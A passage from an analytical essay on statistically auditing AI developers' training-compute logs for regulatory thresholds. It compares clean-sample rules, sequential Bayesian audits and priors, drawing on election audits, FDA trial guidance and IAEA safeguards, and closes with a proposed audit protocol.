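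A regulator would do better to keep the power to inspect again after its last planned inspection. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods. With one inspection for three periods, and a penalty for a caught violation equal to the gain from an undetected one, the inspector should use the inspection in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/3 if it is still unused, and otherwise in the third. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other side obeys the rules until the inspection has happened, but can then break them without being caught.

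### The weakest link

A developer can also choose where to hide computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to interviews and whistleblower programmes. Each layer would have to establish four things: that developers describe their declared uses of chips accurately, that those uses comply with the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. A rational cheat will violate whichever of these conditions the verifiers are worst at checking, so the whole system's chance of detecting cheating is roughly its chance of detecting that violation.

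Sampling a log mainly tests whether the declared uses are accurate. Suppose it has a 95% chance of exposing a false entry, but the inspector has only a 10% chance of discovering computation missing from the log. Deterring a developer with F = 4G takes a 20% chance of detection, so this developer would cheat by leaving computation out, and a larger sample would make no difference. The inspector could cut the sample to five units, which is enough to deter false entries, and use the freed resources to look for missing computation.

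Baker and colleagues note that this reasoning does not account for small violations that add up. In the running example, if half of the hidden 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP were missing from the log, only 2.5% of the logged units would need to be misstated. A sample of 59 would then include a misstated unit 78% of the time instead of 95%. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each check. With a tolerance of 2.5%, a 5% risk limit requires 119 clean units.

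Gan's game adds two conditions. First, the response to cheating must be credible. Each country threatens to resume its own development, which deters the other only if resuming would be better than waiting. Similarly, a regulator's threat of a fine must be one the developer expects it to carry out. Second, the finding must arrive in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the weaker country would need to catch up secretly falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. The monitoring needed to deter it roughly doubles, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

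### Companies that don't calculate

This analysis may seem to credit developers with too much cunning, since a company is thousands of people with different aims and much of what an inspector finds will be carelessness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a discrepancy can arise innocently. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5×10²⁵. Even a pattern of discrepancies may not show intent. Burnat and Davidson cite an audit that found inconsistencies in how online platforms report their content moderation to an EU database but couldn't establish whether the inconsistencies were strategic.

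The first half of this objection is weaker than it looks. Tsebelis shows that the police and drivers reach the same equilibrium if individuals repeat whatever worked last time. Similarly, no executive at a company has to calculate G/(G + F) if teams that label training as research release their models sooner and nobody ever checks. Having many employees also makes deliberate concealment riskier, because any of them could report it. The added risk depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, which is why Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

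The point about honest errors is stronger, because a developer that mislabels units by accident isn't choosing the share of misstated units that is hardest to detect. Its error rate also probably changes slowly from year to year, so past error rates are a reasonable basis for a prior. Inspectors also shouldn't punish honest errors like concealment. Suppose a truthful developer has mislabelled 1% of its units and the inspector imposes the full penalty for any misstated unit in the sample. Telling the truth is then risky too, which makes lying relatively more attractive. With F = G/4, the sample needed for deterrence rises from 32 to 40, and at that size a truthful developer has a 33% chance of being penalized. A graded response avoids this. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers who find something ambiguous should first ask for clarification, then investigate further, and only later consider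 partial penalties.

An inspector can allow for both carelessness and concealment with a risk-maximizing prior. The prior can follow the error rates seen in past audits for true reports, and it puts all its weight for false reports on 5%, the error rate that a developer with something to hide would choose. This prior makes sense here even if the inspector doesn't care about worst-case guarantees.

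## How the prior changes the sample once the risk limit is fixed

When a regulator sets a 5% risk limit and lets inspectors use a prior, the prior's effect on trusted developers' sample sizes depends on how the inspector draws the units. If the inspector draws a fixed number at once and any misstated unit blocks acceptance, the prior does not reduce the sample size. If the inspector can stop or continue as results come in, the prior does affect the sample size, but it mainly changes which logs can be confirmed with small samples, whether those with no errors, those with a few small errors, or those that are only just true.

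### One draw of a fixed size

Under the clean-sample rule, a 5% risk limit requires 59 units, and the prior doesn't appear in the calculation. An inspector with 10% trust and one with 95% trust therefore check the same number of units and make the same decision, although they will publish very different upset probabilities after 59 clean units.

The same thing happens if the plan allows some misstated units. For example, an inspector who draws 93 units at once and has a Beta(1, 40) prior gives the report a 13% chance of being false before the draw. With a 5% threshold on the upset probability, this inspector would accept the report with up to two misstated units in the sample, and the worst-case risk would be 15%. To get the risk down to 5%, the inspector has to tighten the threshold to about 1%, which allows only one misstated unit. An inspector with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior and a 5% threshold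 also allows one, so the two use the same rule once both have calibrated their audits.

An inspector can still make the rule more forgiving by drawing more units:

| Misstated units allowed | Units needed for a 5% risk limit | Chance that a log with 1% misstated units passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove a general version of this result. Their example is a trial of a cancer treatment in 40 children, where the researchers want to show that more than 20% respond. At a 5% error limit, they need 13 responders. They also have results from 40 adults, 12 of whom responded, and want to use these results to make the children's trial more likely to succeed.

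The proof works because questions of this kind have a uniformly most powerful test. Among all tests with the same worst-case error, this one has the best chance of detecting a real effect, whatever the effect's size. Here the test requires a minimum number of responders. The adult results are already fixed when the children's trial begins, so any rule that uses them is still a rule about the children's results and can't beat the best such rule. This is true even of methods that give the adult data more weight when the two groups turn out to be similar.

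Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that researchers must give up strict control of the error rate to benefit from outside data. They discuss guidance from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration that accepts a looser limit for some trials that use prior information. A compute regulator could openly do the same. With a 10% risk limit, developers with good records would need 45 clean units instead of 59.

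Spot checks of AI training can also have this all-or-nothing form. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a single altered block of computation is enough to end the client's trust in the provider. Because the client chooses the sample size from the probability of detection alone, a prior would not change the sample size.

Inspectors may also know that some units are more suspicious than others. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) develops audits for accounts where transactions differ in value and the auditor can predict which ones are wrong, for example with an AI system. Good predictions let the auditor estimate the misstated total from fewer checks, and the method learns to ignore bad predictions. A compute log is more like these accounts than like a set of ballots, because jobs, like transactions, differ in size.

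Such predictions don't reduce the required 59 clean units, though. Suppose an inspector draws from the suspicious half of the log three times as often as from the other half. If a developer hid all of its 2,000 misstated units in the other half, each draw would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one, so the inspector would need 119 clean units to keep the same limit.

### An audit that checks as it goes

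In a sequential audit, the prior acts as a bet on how many units are misstated in a true report. The earlier example of Wald's test was a bet on 1%. If the inspector bets on any other share θ, a correct unit multiplies the score by (1 − θ)/0.95 and a misstated one by θ/0.05, and the inspector still accepts the report at 20. A prior spread over several shares splits the stake between several bets. The results for a 5% tolerance and a 5% risk limit are:

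| Bet | Draws needed with no misstated units | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% misstated | 59 | never | never |
| Half the stake on 0%, half on 1% | 64 | 130 | 170 |
| 1% misstated | 73 | 113 | 153 |
| Stake spread evenly from 0% to 5% | 88 | 134 | 174 |
| 4% misstated | 287 | 309 | 331 |
| Prior-posterior ratio with a uniform prior | 158 | 210 | 254 |

The 5% limit applies to the total chance of false acceptance, across samples with and without errors. If exactly 5% of the log is misstated, a clean run of 59 units has a 4.8% chance. Accepting after such a run, as the bet on 0% does, leaves too little of the 5% to accept any samples with an error. The bet on 1% requires 73 clean units, which have only a 2.4% chance. Samples that pass at 113 draws with one misstated unit add another 1.2%, and the rest is left for samples with more. A prior can't raise the 5% limit, so no prior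 can bring the first column below 59.

The even spread gives a score after n clean units of

20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹) / [(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ]

which is 19.5 at 87 units and 20.3 at 88. The prior-posterior ratio with a uniform prior gives 1 / [(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ], almost exactly a twentieth as much. The reason is that a uniform prior covers every share from 0% to 100%, so only a twentieth of its weight is below the tolerance. The inspector in effect starts with five cents instead of a dollar and needs 70 more clean units to make up for it.

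In return, that inspector gets a ratio that can rule out low shares as well as high ones, so it gives a range for the true share and can show that a report is false. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior to people who have no idea what the true share is, but find that a more concentrated prior does relatively little harm if it is wrong. With a tolerance of only 5%, an inspector who just wants to know whether to accept the report would do better with a prior concentrated on shares below 5%.

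The first column of the table makes the bet on 4% look pointless. Its advantage appears only when a true report has many errors. If the true share is s, the average number of draws is roughly

ln 20 / [(1 − s) × ln((1 − θ)/0.95) + s × ln(θ/0.05)]

The key quantity is the average growth per draw in the logarithm of the score. If this average is negative, the score tends to shrink, and some true reports will never pass, however long the inspector keeps sampling.

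| True share misstated | Bet on 0% | Bet on 1% | Bet on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 draws | 73 draws | 287 draws |
| 1% | 55% ever pass | 121 draws | 368 draws |
| 2% | 30% ever pass | 364 draws | 517 draws |
| 3% | 17% ever pass | about half ever pass | 865 draws |
| 4% | 9% ever pass | about 15% ever pass | 2,660 draws |

The bet on 1% stops working when about 2.5% of the units are misstated, and the bet on 4% stops working at about 4.5%. The bet on 1% is clearly better for a developer with ordinary careless labelling. The bet on 4% would suit a developer whose records are very poor but whose report is still true, though it would still need thousands of draws. A regulator might reasonably prefer to have that developer correct its log first.

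### When the bet is wrong

A wrong bet leaves the risk limit intact but can be very expensive. Spertus (2023), in *COBRA*, simulated an election audit that is mathematically the same as the running example. The winner's margin is 10% of the ballots, and every machine error turns a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner. Each error shifts the margin by two votes, so errors on 5% of the ballots would be enough to reverse the result. The risk limit is also 5%. When the auditor's bet matched the true error rate, the audit took an average of 59 ballots with no errors, 83 with an error rate of 0.5%, 131 with 1% and 177 with 1.5%. (The formula above gives 121 for the third case. Spertus ran 400 simulations of each, so some of the difference is probably chance.)

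Spertus compared these results with a bet from *RiLACS* (2021), which calculates the stake from the reported vote totals. That bet works well in ballot polling, where auditors look at ballots without comparing them with the machine's readings. In Spertus's comparison audit, it needed 1,083 ballots even when there were no errors. In the running example, it is a bet that 4.7% of the units are misstated, which is almost the same as betting that the report is false. An inspector who copied this setting from ballot polling could therefore do 18 times as much work as necessary.

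In a second set of simulations, Spertus tested what happens when auditors guess the error rate wrongly. The contest had 20,000 ballots and a margin of 5%, which corresponds to a tolerance of 2.5%. The auditors expected two-vote errors on 0.01% of the ballots and one-vote errors on 0.1%. Spertus compared three ways of using this guess: keeping it fixed, adjusting it as the auditors saw more ballots, and spreading the stake over a range of rates around it.

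| True rate of two-vote errors | Bet on the true rates | Keep to the guess | Adjust the guess | Spread the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as expected | 124 | 125 | 124 | 131 |
| 1%, a hundred times the guess | 526 | 13,654 | 1,581 | 888 |

Spreading the stake adds about seven ballots to the sample when the guess is right and removes more than 12,000 when it is badly wrong. Spertus considers a 1% rate of two-vote errors unlikely in a real election, because machines should very rarely turn a vote for one candidate into a vote for the other. An inspector of compute logs can't assume that errors are so rare. Nobody has published an error rate for such logs, and classifying a job as training or research takes more judgement than reading a mark on a ballot. Spreading the stake therefore seems more valuable for a log than for an election.

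### The benchmark for two-candidate elections

Huang and colleagues compared priors under a fixed risk limit, using the 20,000-ballot election described earlier, in which at most 2,000 ballots are sampled before a full count. They calibrated every method to a worst-case risk of 5%, so any remaining difference between methods came from the prior or the choice of test.

One of the methods was BRAVO, which *ALPHA* describes as the most widely tried method for risk-limiting audits. BRAVO is Wald's test applied to ballots. The auditor bets that the winner's true share is p₁, usually the reported share or slightly less, and compares this with a tie. If k of the n sampled ballots are for the winner, the score is

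p₁ᵏ × (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 0.5ⁿ

and the auditor accepts the result when the score reaches 1/α. Huang and colleagues gave their elections no reported result, so they simply tried several values of p₁.

| Method | Calibrated threshold | Average ballots if the winner has 52% | 55% | 70% | Chance of passing within 2,000 ballots at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | 0.2% | 1,623 | 637 | 46 | 35% |
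| Beta(100, 100) | 1.2% | 1,551 | 616 | 97 | 48% |
| Beta(500, 500) | 3.6% | 1,582 | 709 | 149 | 53% |
| Risk-maximizing prior | 6.1% | 1,742 | 813 | 41 | 19% |
| BRAVO, p₁ = 55% | 5.3% | 1,549 | 562 | 85 | 37% |
| BRAVO, p₁ = 70% | 5.8% | 1,828 | 1,592 | 37 | 9% |

(For the four Bayesian methods, the threshold is an upset probability. For BRAVO it is the value of α in the rule. Some thresholds are above 5% because of the cap on the sample.)

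BRAVO has the lowest average sample when the winner's actual share matches the share it assumes, at 562 ballots for a 55% winner and 37 for a 70% winner. This agrees with the theory, since Wald's test has the smallest average sample of any test of the same two hypotheses if nothing limits the sample size. But assuming 70% works badly when the winner has 52%, because the method uses up its permitted risk on samples with large leads, which a 52% winner rarely produces. The uniform prior never has the lowest average, but its average is always within a quarter of the lowest in the table.

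Rivest designed *ClipAudit* (2017) so that auditors wouldn't have to choose a bet. In an example where the winner had 60% of the vote and the risk limit was 10%, it needed 143 ballots on average, compared with 119 for BRAVO. But it avoids BRAVO's tendency to end in a full recount when the true result is closer to a tie than to the bet. Huang and colleagues found that it performed almost exactly like the uniform prior. They also suggest that such differences may matter less in practice than how officials store and handle the ballots.

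The averages leave out the work of a full count. The table records an audit that reaches 2,000 ballots without an answer as 2,000, although officials then have to count every ballot. The Beta(500, 500) prior, which Huang and colleagues call consistently poor, confirms a winner with 52% of the vote 53% of the time, against 37% for BRAVO with a bet on 55%. If a full count takes as much work as checking 20,000 ballots one at a time, the average work per audit is equivalent to checking about 11,000 ballots for Beta(500, 500) and 14,100 for BRAVO. An inspector of a compute log should probably give the work of a full check more weight than election officials do, because it would mean investigating all 40,000 units.

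### From a boundary of 50% to one of 5%

The benchmark's sample sizes don't apply to compute logs. An election audit tests whether the winner's share is above 50%, whereas the running example tests whether the misstated share is below 5%. A 55% winner and a log with no misstatements are both five percentage points from the boundary, but the first takes about 560 draws and the second takes 59. With a bet on 55%, a vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.1 and a vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The two kinds of vote are almost equally common, so their effects nearly cancel out. In a log with no misstatements, every draw raises the score.

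The priors used for elections don't suit compute reports either. A uniform prior is neutral about a two-candidate election because half of its weight is on each side of 50%, but it isn't neutral about a compute report with a boundary of 5%. Beta(100, 100) is a prior for a close election, but for a compute log it would mean that about half the units are misstated. An equivalent prior for a log would have to be concentrated around 5%, like Beta(10, 190).

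BRAVO's usual bet is also a problem here because it starts from the reported result, and a developer's report implies that no units are misstated. An inspector who used that figure unchanged would bet on an error rate of 0%, and the audit could never accept the report after finding one error. In elections, setting p₁ slightly below the reported share is a precaution in case the winner won by less than officials announced. For a compute log, the inspector almost always has to bet on an error rate above 0%.

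The reason that no method wins everywhere does carry over. Each prior divides the same allowed risk of false acceptance differently, so saving draws on one kind of true report requires more draws on another. In both settings, an extreme bet can also leave most of the allowed risk unused. If an inspector bet on 4% but stopped at 300 draws, only a sample that began with 287 clean units could pass, and the real risk would be about four in ten million, far below the 5% limit. When Huang and colleagues ran BRAVO with a bet on 51%, a standard 5% setting and the usual cap of 2,000 ballots, its real risk was 0.029%. After they calibrated it, the average sample for a 55% winner fell from 1,505 ballots to 791.

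### Minimum samples and larger batches

Some priors lead auditors to stop too early. After a lucky run of votes for the reported winner, an audit with the uniform prior can accept the result within a few dozen ballots, and some of those results are wrong. These early errors use up part of the risk limit, leaving less for close contests that need a long sample. Huang and colleagues tested a minimum sample of 300 ballots as a remedy. With the uniform prior, the average sample fell from 1,623 to 1,547 ballots for a 52% winner and from 637 to 601 for a 55% winner, but rose from 46 to 300 for a 70% winner. With the risk-maximizing prior, the average for a 55% winner fell further, from 813 to 587 ballots. BRAVO with a bet on 70% needed more ballots on average in all three cases.

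A minimum sample for a compute log would involve the same trade-off. An inspector who never accepts a log before checking 93 units does 34 more checks than necessary on a spotless log, which could pass at 59. But if the inspector looks at the evidence only once, a log with 1% of its units misstated has a 76% chance of passing at 93 units, compared with 55% at 59. The extra checks seem worthwhile if the inspector expects honest mistakes, but wasteful if the developer's records are nearly perfect.

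Election officials also prefer to draw ballots in large batches. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) explains that every round takes time to organize, that officials have to find and unseal a storage box for each group of ballots, and that a small sample is more likely to show the loser ahead by chance, which could feed misinformation. The method that draws the fewest ballots on average therefore does not always take the least work. The same is likely true of compute logs, since each new batch might require another request for records and more time from the developer's engineers.

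Larger batches can waste ballots if auditors use a rule designed for single draws. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with batches of 20 ballots. The score passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but is below it at the 40th and 60th, so auditors who check only at the end of each batch have to continue to the 80th.

Zagórski and colleagues solve this by comparing the probability of doing at least this well, instead of the probability of exactly this sample. This would have halved the number of ballots for large first rounds in the 2016 U.S. presidential election. However, the auditors have to fix the batch sizes in advance. Broadrick and colleagues remove that restriction with a rule that keeps the risk limit even if a hostile auditor chooses the size of each new batch after seeing the last one. In their example,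 the first round of 17,272 ballots falls one vote short of the threshold. The fixed plan then requires a total of 43,180 ballots, whereas the flexible plan allows a total of 34,078, with a 90% chance of finishing there.

The improvement would be smaller for a compute log. If the inspector bets on a 1% misstatement rate, they can accept the log under Wald's rule after 113 draws that include one misstated unit. If the inspector draws a single batch and uses Zagórski and colleagues' comparison, 101 draws are enough. A plan calibrated for exactly one look at the sample needs 93.

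Errors in a log are also rare enough that the inspector can stop only at certain sample sizes. Morin and colleagues show that a Bayesian audit of a two-candidate election reduces to a list of cutoffs, one for each sample size. The list for a compute log is very short. With the bet on 1%, the score can first reach 20 only at 73 draws with no misstated units, 113 with one, 153 with two, and so on in steps of 40. An inspector who checks the evidence only at those points will stop at the same draw as one who checks it after every draw.

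The inspector could also start with a larger batch. If 1% of the log is misstated, the report has a 48% chance of passing after 73 units and a 72% chance of passing by 113. If the inspector investigates all 113 at once and looks only at the total, the chance of passing is 69%. That drop of three percentage points may well be worth accepting to avoid a second round of requests to the developer.

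## Whether the prior can be agreed before inspection

A developer and a regulator are unlikely to agree on how much trust the developer deserves, but an uncalibrated Bayesian audit would require them to, because the prior determines how much error the audit tolerates. More trust means a smaller sample and a higher worst-case risk. Both a developer hiding a crossing and an honest one that doesn't want outsiders in its records would ask for a lot of trust, so the regulator learns nothing from the request. If the regulator proposed a prior of 50%, the developer asked for 90% and they settled on 70%, the sample would be 41 clean units and the worst-case risk would be 12%. They could agree on the 70% without discussing that risk.

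Once the audit is calibrated, the choice of prior can't raise the risk above 5%. Under the clean-sample rule, the prior has no effect on the sample, so the parties don't need to agree on one. In a sequential audit, the prior is only a guess about how many units an honest developer mislabels. A bad guess just makes the audit longer, so the regulator has little reason to object to the developer's choice as long as the developer pays for the extra draws.

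The two sides would then argue about the risk limit, the tolerance, the stopping rule and the sampling frame, any of which can change the sample a lot. Suppose a cloud provider's billing records already confirm that half of the other work in the running example was for customers. If the inspector leaves that half out of the sampling frame, the gap of 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP is 10% of the remaining work, and the inspector needs only 29 clean units instead of 59.

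This is a legitimate way to use what the regulator already knows. But it gives the developer a reason to hide training in the unsampled half, so the billing records must be as reliable as the sampling they replace.

All four choices leave room for hard bargaining, but they seem easier to settle than trust because a regulator can make most of them once and apply them to all developers.

### How drug and device companies agree on priors

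Medical regulators already negotiate priors with companies that want a particular result. The U.S. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends that the company and the agency agree on the prior and the statistical model before a trial starts, which often takes several rounds of discussion. Changing the prior later "may imperil the scientific validity of the trial results". An outside advisory panel can still question a prior that the company and the agency have agreed on.

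In its device guidance, the agency prefers priors from earlier studies, including unfavourable ones, to priors from expert opinion. It also asks companies to show their false-positive rates, which they estimate by simulating trials of a device that falls just short of deserving approval. This is the same worst case as a log with exactly 5% misstated units. The agency may accept a higher rate when the prior information is good. If the rate is too high, one remedy it lists is to calculate an average over the prior instead, which can hide the worst case.

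Two of the guidance's rules of thumb would be useful for compute reports. The first is that the prior probability of the company's claim should be lower than the probability needed to accept it. This would rule out the inspector with 95% trust, who accepts a report without checking anything. The second is that the prior may be too strong if it counts for more patients than the trial has. If we apply this loosely to the running example, a prior of 90% trust outweighs the sample, because it replaces 43 of the 58 units that a neutral inspector would check and leaves only 15 to check. The prior would stop outweighing the sample if trust fell to about 80%.

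The agency's newer draft for medicines, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also wants companies to specify and justify the prior in advance. To stop them from picking favourable studies, it tells them to set the criteria for including a study before they search for any, and to explain each exclusion. It then offers three ways to define success:

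- calibrate the Bayesian threshold to a false-positive rate, typically 2.5%;
- rely directly on the posterior probability, if the prior accurately summarizes what people knew beforehand;
- weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

A company that calibrates has to show its false-positive rate. If the company and the agency agree that calibration is unnecessary, the company reports other measures, such as how often a positive conclusion would be correct under various priors. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), most Bayesian trials at the agency so far have used calibration. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) finds that most of the successful ones did. So the medical precedent strongly supports fixing the prior early, but gives less support to dropping the worst-case limit.

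The FDA draft argues against judging priors by their false-positive rates. If a prior assumes that a drug has some effect, it is inconsistent to judge that prior by what would happen if the drug had none. This argument is reasonable for a drug, because nobody chooses whether it works, but less convincing for a compute report, which a developer can deliberately make false.

Drug companies also have a reason to reach agreement quickly, since they can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. A developer that reports a total under the threshold has a reason to delay, because its model is already free of the extra duties and a long argument about the prior would only postpone the inspection. A compute rule would therefore need a default prior that applies if the two sides don't agree by a deadline.

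### Five possible sources

The simplest option is to write the prior into regulation. Newcomers and established developers would start from the same prior, and nobody could change it for a single inspection, although developers could lobby while officials were drafting the rule. Choosing the prior is difficult. Even "neutral" is ambiguous, because a prior that is flat on one scale may not be flat on another. In the running example, the true total could be anywhere from 0.8×10²⁵ to 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP. The report has a 5% chance of being true under a prior that is flat over that range, and a 12.5% chance under one that is flat over the logarithm of the total.

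A risk-maximizing prior avoids most of this choice. It gives the developer little to manipulate, and newcomers face the same test as everyone else. Its drawback is political, because it requires the regulator to announce a 50% chance that the report is false, which seems like an accusation. The regulator could instead publish the Bayes factor, which readers can use without agreeing on a prior. If the factor reaches 20 in favor of the report, a reader who began with 90% trust would have about 0.6% doubt, and one who began with 10% trust would have 31% doubt.

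Public estimates of training compute look more objective. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a database of them, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives each confidence label a 90% interval. Suppose its estimate for the example's model happened to equal the reported 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the inspector puts the whole chance of a crossing on the hardest case, the results are:

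| Epoch AI's label | 90% interval | Chance of a crossing | Clean units for a 5% upset probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 37% | 47 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 44% | 53 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 46% | 55 |

Even the best estimate reduces the number of clean units needed by only 11 compared with 50% trust, because the report is close to the threshold. Without calibration, that reduction would raise the worst-case risk from 5% to 9%. If the estimate were 2×10²⁵ FLOP with the top label, the chance that compute crossed the threshold would be 85%, and the inspector would need 92 clean units. Public estimates therefore seem more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it.

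They are also open to manipulation. Epoch AI labels a figure "Confident" when the developer has reported the details directly, so a developer could publish a false number and then cite the database as support. Estimates from hardware depend less on the developer's word, but utilization typically ranges from 30% to 50%, so the same chip-hours could mean 0.75×10²⁵ or 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP, on either side of the threshold. The database also records fine-tuning separately, whereas the EU total includes it.

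A fourth possibility is the developer's own record. Financial auditors use past results in this way, and the record is probably the most informative source about careless labelling. It is a worse guide to concealment, partly because developers can exploit the trust they have earned. Under the test in the FDA device guidance, old studies belong in a prior only if experts have no reason to expect the new result to differ from the old ones in a particular direction. A developer whose earlier models were all far below the threshold would fail this test, because it had no reason to lie in those reports but has one now.

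Relying on past records also favours established companies. If an inspector gives 60% weight to last year's 58 clean units, an established developer has to show 23 this year and a newcomer 58. A calibrated audit reduces this gap from 35 units to 15 without weakening the test for either developer. A developer whose record suggests a 1% error rate could pass after 73 clean units, while a newcomer that spread its bet evenly across error rates from 0% to 5% would need 88.

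The developer could also name the prior and pay a penalty if the prior turns out to be wrong. This works badly without calibration. A developer that claims 90% trust faces 15 checks, which have a 54% chance of exposing a log with 5% misstated units. To deter a false report, the penalty would have to be at least 86% of the gain from it, and the regulator doesn't know that gain. A developer that claims 95% trust faces no checks, so no penalty would deter it.

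With calibration, the idea works much better. The developer names the error rate it expects in its labels, the inspector bets on that rate, and the developer pays for each unit. The approximate average number of draws is:

| True error rate | Developer names 0.5% | Names 1% | Names 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 87 | 91 | 114 |
| 1% | 131 | 121 | 139 |
| 2% | may never pass | 364 | 247 |

In each row, the developer pays least by naming its true error rate. This holds for these bets in general, because the score grows fastest on average when the bet matches the truth. A developer that claims better records than it has pays more, and one that hides a crossing still has at most a 5% chance of passing. A newcomer may not know its error rate, and a small firm would feel the cost more. The regulator could help by paying for the first 59 units. No audit under this limit can accept a report before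 the 59th unit, so the subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to be accurate.

### Nuclear inspectors and election officials

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to inspect countries that would never agree on how far to trust one another. Its sampling rule doesn't ask them to. As *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains, the agency plans for a given chance of finding at least one defective item if enough material is missing to make up a "significant quantity". For low-enriched uranium, that is 75 kg of uranium-235. If a store has N items and a country would have to falsify d of them to obtain that much, the sample is

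n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the accepted chance of missing all the falsified items. This is the clean-sample rule in another form. With 40,000 units, 2,000 misstated ones and β = 5%, it gives 60, one more than the earlier formula. The exact calculation never differs from the IAEA's approximation by more than three items in the cases that matter for safeguards.

The rule has no term for a country's honesty. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* studies an operator that takes all the material from as few items as possible, which is the nuclear version of a developer that misstates no more units than it needs to. (The paper tests what happens when items have different masses. Equal units of logged compute are meant to avoid that problem.)

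People had to settle how much missing nuclear material matters and how likely inspectors should be to notice. The standard inspection agreement left the key terms undefined. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts considered them for several years and in 1977 proposed numbers for the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The significant quantity corresponds to the tolerance in a compute audit, and the probability of detection corresponds to the risk limit.

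Under its "State-level concept", the IAEA plans inspections around each state as a whole, taking account of factors such as the country's nuclear industry and the agency's experience of working there. In the early 2010s Russia and some other members objected that this left room for subjective and unequal treatment, and the agency responded by setting out the factors it would consider. An AI developer would probably make the same complaint if its bad record led to a larger sample. A regulator that wants to use developers' records would do well to publish the factors and their weights before it knows which companies they will hurt.

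In election rules, "risk limit" can have two meanings. Rivest, writing after Colorado's 2017 audits, suggested using "risk-limiting audit" for both the frequentist and the Bayesian kind, though he recognized that "risk" means something different in each. If a law used the term that broadly, officials could meet a 5% limit with an audit like the one that accepted a tied election about 25% of the time in Vora's tests. If the law instead defined the limit as the largest chance of accepting a wrong outcome, a Bayesian audit would qualify only after calibration. A compute rule would therefore need to define the limit as well as set the percentage.

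### A protocol for the running example

The best time to settle the prior is before the log exists, when neither side knows what errors it will contain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check the notice before granting access. Erben and colleagues propose notification when a developer commits resources to the initial training run. But a developer that expects to stay just under 10²⁵ FLOP might never have to notify anyone, and reports from such developers are the most worth checking. To cover them, the duty to notify would have to start at a lower figure, such as 0.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

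A protocol for the example could then run as follows:

1. The regulator sets the rules for all developers: a 5% risk limit, the unit size, the formula for the tolerance and the definition of a misstated unit. A unit with missing records counts as misstated.
2. Before training, the developer names the error rate it expects in its labels, here 1%. If it misses the deadline, the regulator spreads the bet evenly from 0% to 5%.
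3. After training, the developer has a month to correct the log. It then gives the regulator the report and the log, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed an entry.
4. The regulator checks the list of 40,000 units, calculates the 5% tolerance and fixes the points at which it will look at the evidence: 73, 113, 153 and 193 units.
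5. The regulator publishes the plan, including the bet, the stopping points, the software and the method for turning random digits into a selection of units.
6. The regulator, the developer and an outside observer each contribute digits to the random draw in public.
7. Reviewers who don't know the current score classify the sampled units. The regulator accepts the report if the score has reached 20 at one of the stopping points.
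8. If the score is still below 20 after 193 units, the developer can pay to continue with the same score or submit to a full check. It can't ask for a fresh sample.

The plan should also state how often it would accept different logs. The FDA asks device companies for a similar table. For this plan it would be:

| True share misstated | Chance of acceptance within 193 units |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
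| 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.05% |

If the developer continues past 193 units, the chance of accepting a log with 5% misstated units rises a little but stays below 5%.

Publishing the whole plan could reveal a trade secret. Anyone who knows the reported total can divide the gap of 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP by the 5% tolerance and learn that the developer used 4.0×10²⁵ FLOP for other work. They can also work out the tolerance from the stopping points. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even basic facts such as compute capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. If the reported total is public, the regulator could publish the formulas and a fingerprint of the page with the numbers, and show the page only to an independent auditor. This would still prove that nobody changed the plan after the draw, but the public would have to rely on the auditor for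 the rest.

The definition of a misstated unit may cause more trouble than the prior. Suppose 1% of the log is clearly mislabelled, and another 1% consists of synthetic-data jobs whose status is debatable. The report has a 90% chance of passing within 193 units if the reviewers count the debatable jobs as correct, but a 56% chance if they count them as misstated. The developer and the regulator should therefore work through some typical borderline jobs together before the draw, and publish their rulings with the plan.

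## What sampling a log cannot establish

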